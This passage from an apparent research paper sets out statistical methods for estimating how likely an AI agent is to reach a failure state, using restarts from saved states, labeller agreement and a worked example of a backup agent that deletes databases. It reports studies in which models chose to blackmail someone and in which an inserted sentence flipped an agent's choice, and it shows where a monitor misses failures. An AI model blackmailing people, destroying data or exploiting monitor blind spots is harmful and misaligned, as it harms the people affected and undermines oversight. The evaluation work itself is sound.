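Specific rules seem to help people agree. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, has a separate safety criterion for each case, and two people agreed on 210 of 216 runs. For *ATBench* (2026), three people sorted 50 unsafe runs using one general scheme. They matched the final label for the kind of harm in 80 to 88% of runs, but they matched the label for how the agent failed in only 60 to 72%. Sorting runs into many categories is harder than judging whether a run is safe, so the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap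 within *ATBench* is a reason to define $B$ by what happened to the data.

Raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare. If two people each put a random 2% of states in $B$, they will agree on about 96% of states. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the two random labellers, kappa is 0. Two experts in Tang and colleagues' study agreed on 86.1% of 158 typical outputs, with a kappa of 0.78, and did almost as well on 40 borderline ones.

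Labellers should see each record only up to the state they are labelling, so that the ending can't influence them. If they disagree because the rule is unclear, the team should rewrite the rule, test the new version on fresh records, and keep the original labels. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people labelled each of 243 items. They all agreed on 165, and on 11 they gave three different answers. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases but recorded their decisions separately, so readers can still see how much the labellers disagreed.

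### What a restart requires

A restart returns the agent and its environment to a saved state and lets the run continue. Every continuation needs the same environment, full context and sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

The environment and the context must come from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for coding agents, saves the file system and the matching context after every turn. Each attempt has its own virtual machine, and any process the agent starts must end by the end of the turn, so everything that persists is on the disk.

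When an agent has an open database connection, copying its program also requires copying the database, as *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) points out. The team should also state what its restore method leaves out. For example, *AgentRewind* (2026) restores only the files it tracks in one workspace.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores files and running processes, and reverses changes to remote services with compensating actions, such as writing the old rows back into a database. After a rollback, it also gives the agent a description of earlier attempts and how they ended. This can stop the agent from repeating a mistake, but it would make a committor estimate unreliable, because the second continuation would start with a different context from the first. A team using such a system for restarts would have to leave those descriptions out.

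Saved states should come from the agent's own runs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied four models in a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail someone, sampling 100 continuations for each sentence in 20 reasoning traces per model. Inserting hand-written sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings had much larger effects when the model had generated them itself at that point. An agent may therefore behave differently when continuing from an edited transcript than from one it would produce itself. All 80 original traces ended in blackmail, so the continuations give valid probabilities for those states but don't show how often ordinary runs reach them.

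People and some outside systems can't be reset. The safest substitute is a test account, a simulated service or a model playing the user, though $q$ then describes the agent with that substitute. If no good substitute exists, the team can block the irreversible command and record the attempt, which gives the committor for an attempt instead of a breach. The team can also find ordinary runs that passed through similar states and count how many ended in failure. This requires no restarts but assumes the states are similar in every way that affects the outcome.

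### How many restarts

The most useful states to save are those just before a run enters $A$ or $B$, because a different boundary would reclassify them. If 14 of 100 continuations from such a state reach $B$, the estimated committor is 0.14, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.22. If 56 of 400 reach $B$, the estimate is the same but the interval is narrower, from 0.11 to 0.18.

States with $q$ near 0 or 1 need fewer restarts. If all 20 continuations from a state fail, the lower 95% limit for $q$ is 0.86, which is above the 0.85 threshold for a point of no return.

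### Remaining risk inside the safe basin

For the fourth step, the team starts $n$ runs from states in $A$ and follows each for a fixed number of steps. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a failure, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. If one run fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

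In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that passes every prompt could still have a failure rate of up to 0.57%. Passing every prompt is also weak evidence of improvement when failures are rare, because a model with a 0.1% failure rate is 0.77 times as likely to do so as one with a 0.05% failure rate.

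The formula is valid only if the runs are independent and the team fixed $n$ in advance. A team that stops as soon as the results look good needs a different calculation. Restarting repeatedly from only a few states breaks independence. Suppose 1% of the states in $A$ contain a hidden scheduled job that always causes a failure. If the team makes 100 restarts from each of 30 randomly chosen states, it has a 74% chance of missing the problem despite making 3,000 runs. It would almost certainly find the problem with one run from each of 3,000 randomly chosen states.

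Even then, the limit applies to the average over the states the team sampled. The earlier bound on the gap between $F$ and $q$ depends on the riskiest state in $A$, which this test may miss.

### One label, different histories

Suppose the team saves 100 states labelled "deleting" and restarts each 20 times. The 100 committor estimates will differ by chance even if all the states have the same true committor. Chemists face the same problem when they test whether one measurement of a molecule is enough to predict its committor. *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction* (2020) explains that the spread of estimates in such a test combines sampling noise with true differences in the committor. *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism* (2026) uses 100 configurations with 20 restarts each to study how salt crystals form.

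Let $\mu$ be the mean of the estimates, $s$ their standard deviation and $N$ the number of restarts per state. The variance of the true committors is then approximately

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N s^2 - \mu(1-\mu)}{N-1}.$$

In the earlier example, the "deleting" label covered states with committors of 0.02 and 0.26, depending on whether the agent had checked for a second copy. With 20 restarts per state, the committor estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with about 0.08 if every state had a committor of 0.14. After finding the excess spread, the team can compare states by history, discover that the check matters, and split the label. The team can also look for the same problem in ordinary logs, using the memory tests described earlier.

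Runs from a single saved state can end differently even when the state isn't missing a variable. *Divergent Paths* (2026) examined agents diagnosing simulated patients, with ten runs per model on each of 20 scenarios. Resampling only the final diagnosis ten times for each run usually gave consistent results. But for weaker models, the diagnosis was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of runs, even though the evidence they had gathered was the same across the resamples.

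### Trying other definitions

The last step is to recalculate the committors, the failure rate and the states a monitor would flag. Tang and colleagues did a limited version of this by including or excluding the cases that were hard to score. The share of safe actions changed by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the ranking of the eight agents stayed the same.

Changing what counts as safe had a larger effect. AutoGLM 9B took an unsafe action in 9.5% of cases, the second-lowest share of the eight. But it did nothing useful in 71.5% of cases and took the safe action in 19.0%, which puts it fifth. An evaluation that counts every harmless outcome as safe would score it 90.5% safe.

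Detailed records let researchers try other definitions without new runs. Macar and colleagues sorted each outcome into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, so anyone with their data could widen the failure set to include veiled threats. For the backup agent, the records should include every deletion, restore and scheduled job.

### Apparent commitment

Two 2026 studies suggest that it is too early to put a run in $B$ when the model first strongly favours a harmful action.

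In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues tested 16 open models on four sets of maths and science questions. They stopped each model's reasoning every 16 tokens, sampled 16 continuations with the original settings, and recorded how often each final answer came up. In some runs, the right answer was the most common at first, lost its lead, and regained it by the end, while in others it never regained the lead.

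Some of these switches may be sampling noise. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 throughout and a wrong answer has 0.4, the wrong answer leads in about 14% of samples of 16. The chance that it leads at least once over 14 intermediate points is 88%. More samples would reduce this noise, but a 240-token trace already needs 256 continuations.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions, forced an immediate choice among four moves, and measured the probability of each. These are probabilities of an immediate answer rather than committors, because the researchers did not sample continuations.

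When the model's eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preferred move still changed later with probability 0.089, and always changed back by the end. Any other move with a probability above 0.9 must have lost its lead before the end. The chance that a preference this strong will change at some point is therefore at least 0.089.

Outside text could also change the preference. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct. Even when the eventual move had a probability of at least 0.95, the sentence switched the forced choice in 62.5% of cases. The hand-written sentences in *Thought Branches* had little effect, perhaps because those models kept reasoning and could disregard them.

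Both studies identify commitment by looking back over the whole trace to find when a preference stopped changing. A rule for $A$ or $B$ can't do this, so a backup agent that strongly favours a deletion should stay in the intermediate region until it acts. Restarts from that state can measure how dangerous it is.

The results show that a strong preference can reverse, but they don't measure the probability that an agent with real tools will abandon a harmful plan. Neither study tests safety, since the worst outcome is a wrong answer or a bad move, and neither defines a failure set or a return to safety.

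### A report for the backup agent

A failure rate means little without the details of the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results from several AI developers. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while one for Google's Gemini counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A reported rate of 0% would mean something different in each case, and readers couldn't assess it without the number of trials.

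The form below gives the details for the backup agent. The committors follow from the transition probabilities in the earlier examples, and the other details are invented. To keep the arithmetic the same, $A$ leaves out the ten clean steps suggested earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent version | Model release of 1 September 2026, prompt version 12, storage tools version 3, temperature 0.7 |
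| Task mix | 80% routine clean-ups, 20% urgent requests to free disk space |
| State variables | Current activity; backups of each database; whether the agent checked for a newer copy; whether it has ever deleted a last copy; days left to recover deleted files; working passwords; scheduled jobs and shared links |
| $A$ | Every database has a verified backup, no job or link created by the agent remains, and its deletion password has expired |
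| $B$ | The agent, or a job it created, has deleted the last backup of a database, even if someone later restores it |
| Labeller | A program that checks the storage after each deletion; two people checked 200 states and agreed on 194 (kappa 0.85) |
| Restarts | 20 from each of 100 saved deleting states, with simulated storage and a simulated clock |
| Horizon | None for $q$; 50 steps for the risk inside $A$ |
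| Other endings | 40 of 2,000 continuations stopped in neither set; counting them all as safe or all as failures gives 0.18 or 0.20 |
| $q$ in the deleting state | 0.19 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.20); standard deviation between states, after removing chance, 0.02 |
| Risk inside $A$ | 198 of 3,000 runs from separate states reached $B$ within 50 steps: 6.6% (5.8% to 7.5%) |

This agent would fail a requirement that the risk inside $A$ stay below 1% over 50 steps.

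The next table gives the results under four definitions, with a monitor threshold of 0.05. Failures are counted per 1,000 times the agent starts deleting, and include failures that happen after it has returned to $A$. The calculation assumes that any leftover job has run or been removed before the agent starts deleting again.

| Definition | $q$, drafting | $q$, deleting | Failures | States flagged before $B$ |
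|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the form | 0.053 | 0.186 | 186 | Drafting, deleting, leftover job |
| $A$ also allows leftover jobs | 0.041 | 0.143 | 186 | Deleting |
| $B$ is permanent loss only | 0.011 | 0.039 | 39 | Leftover job, recoverable deletion |
| $B$ starts when the agent deletes without checking | 0.286 | 1 | 1,000 | Drafting |

If $A$ includes states with leftover jobs, 43 of the 186 failures start where the monitor can't flag them. If only permanent loss counts as failure, the monitor doesn't raise an alarm while the agent is deleting files, until the last copy of a file is already gone or a leftover job is waiting to run.
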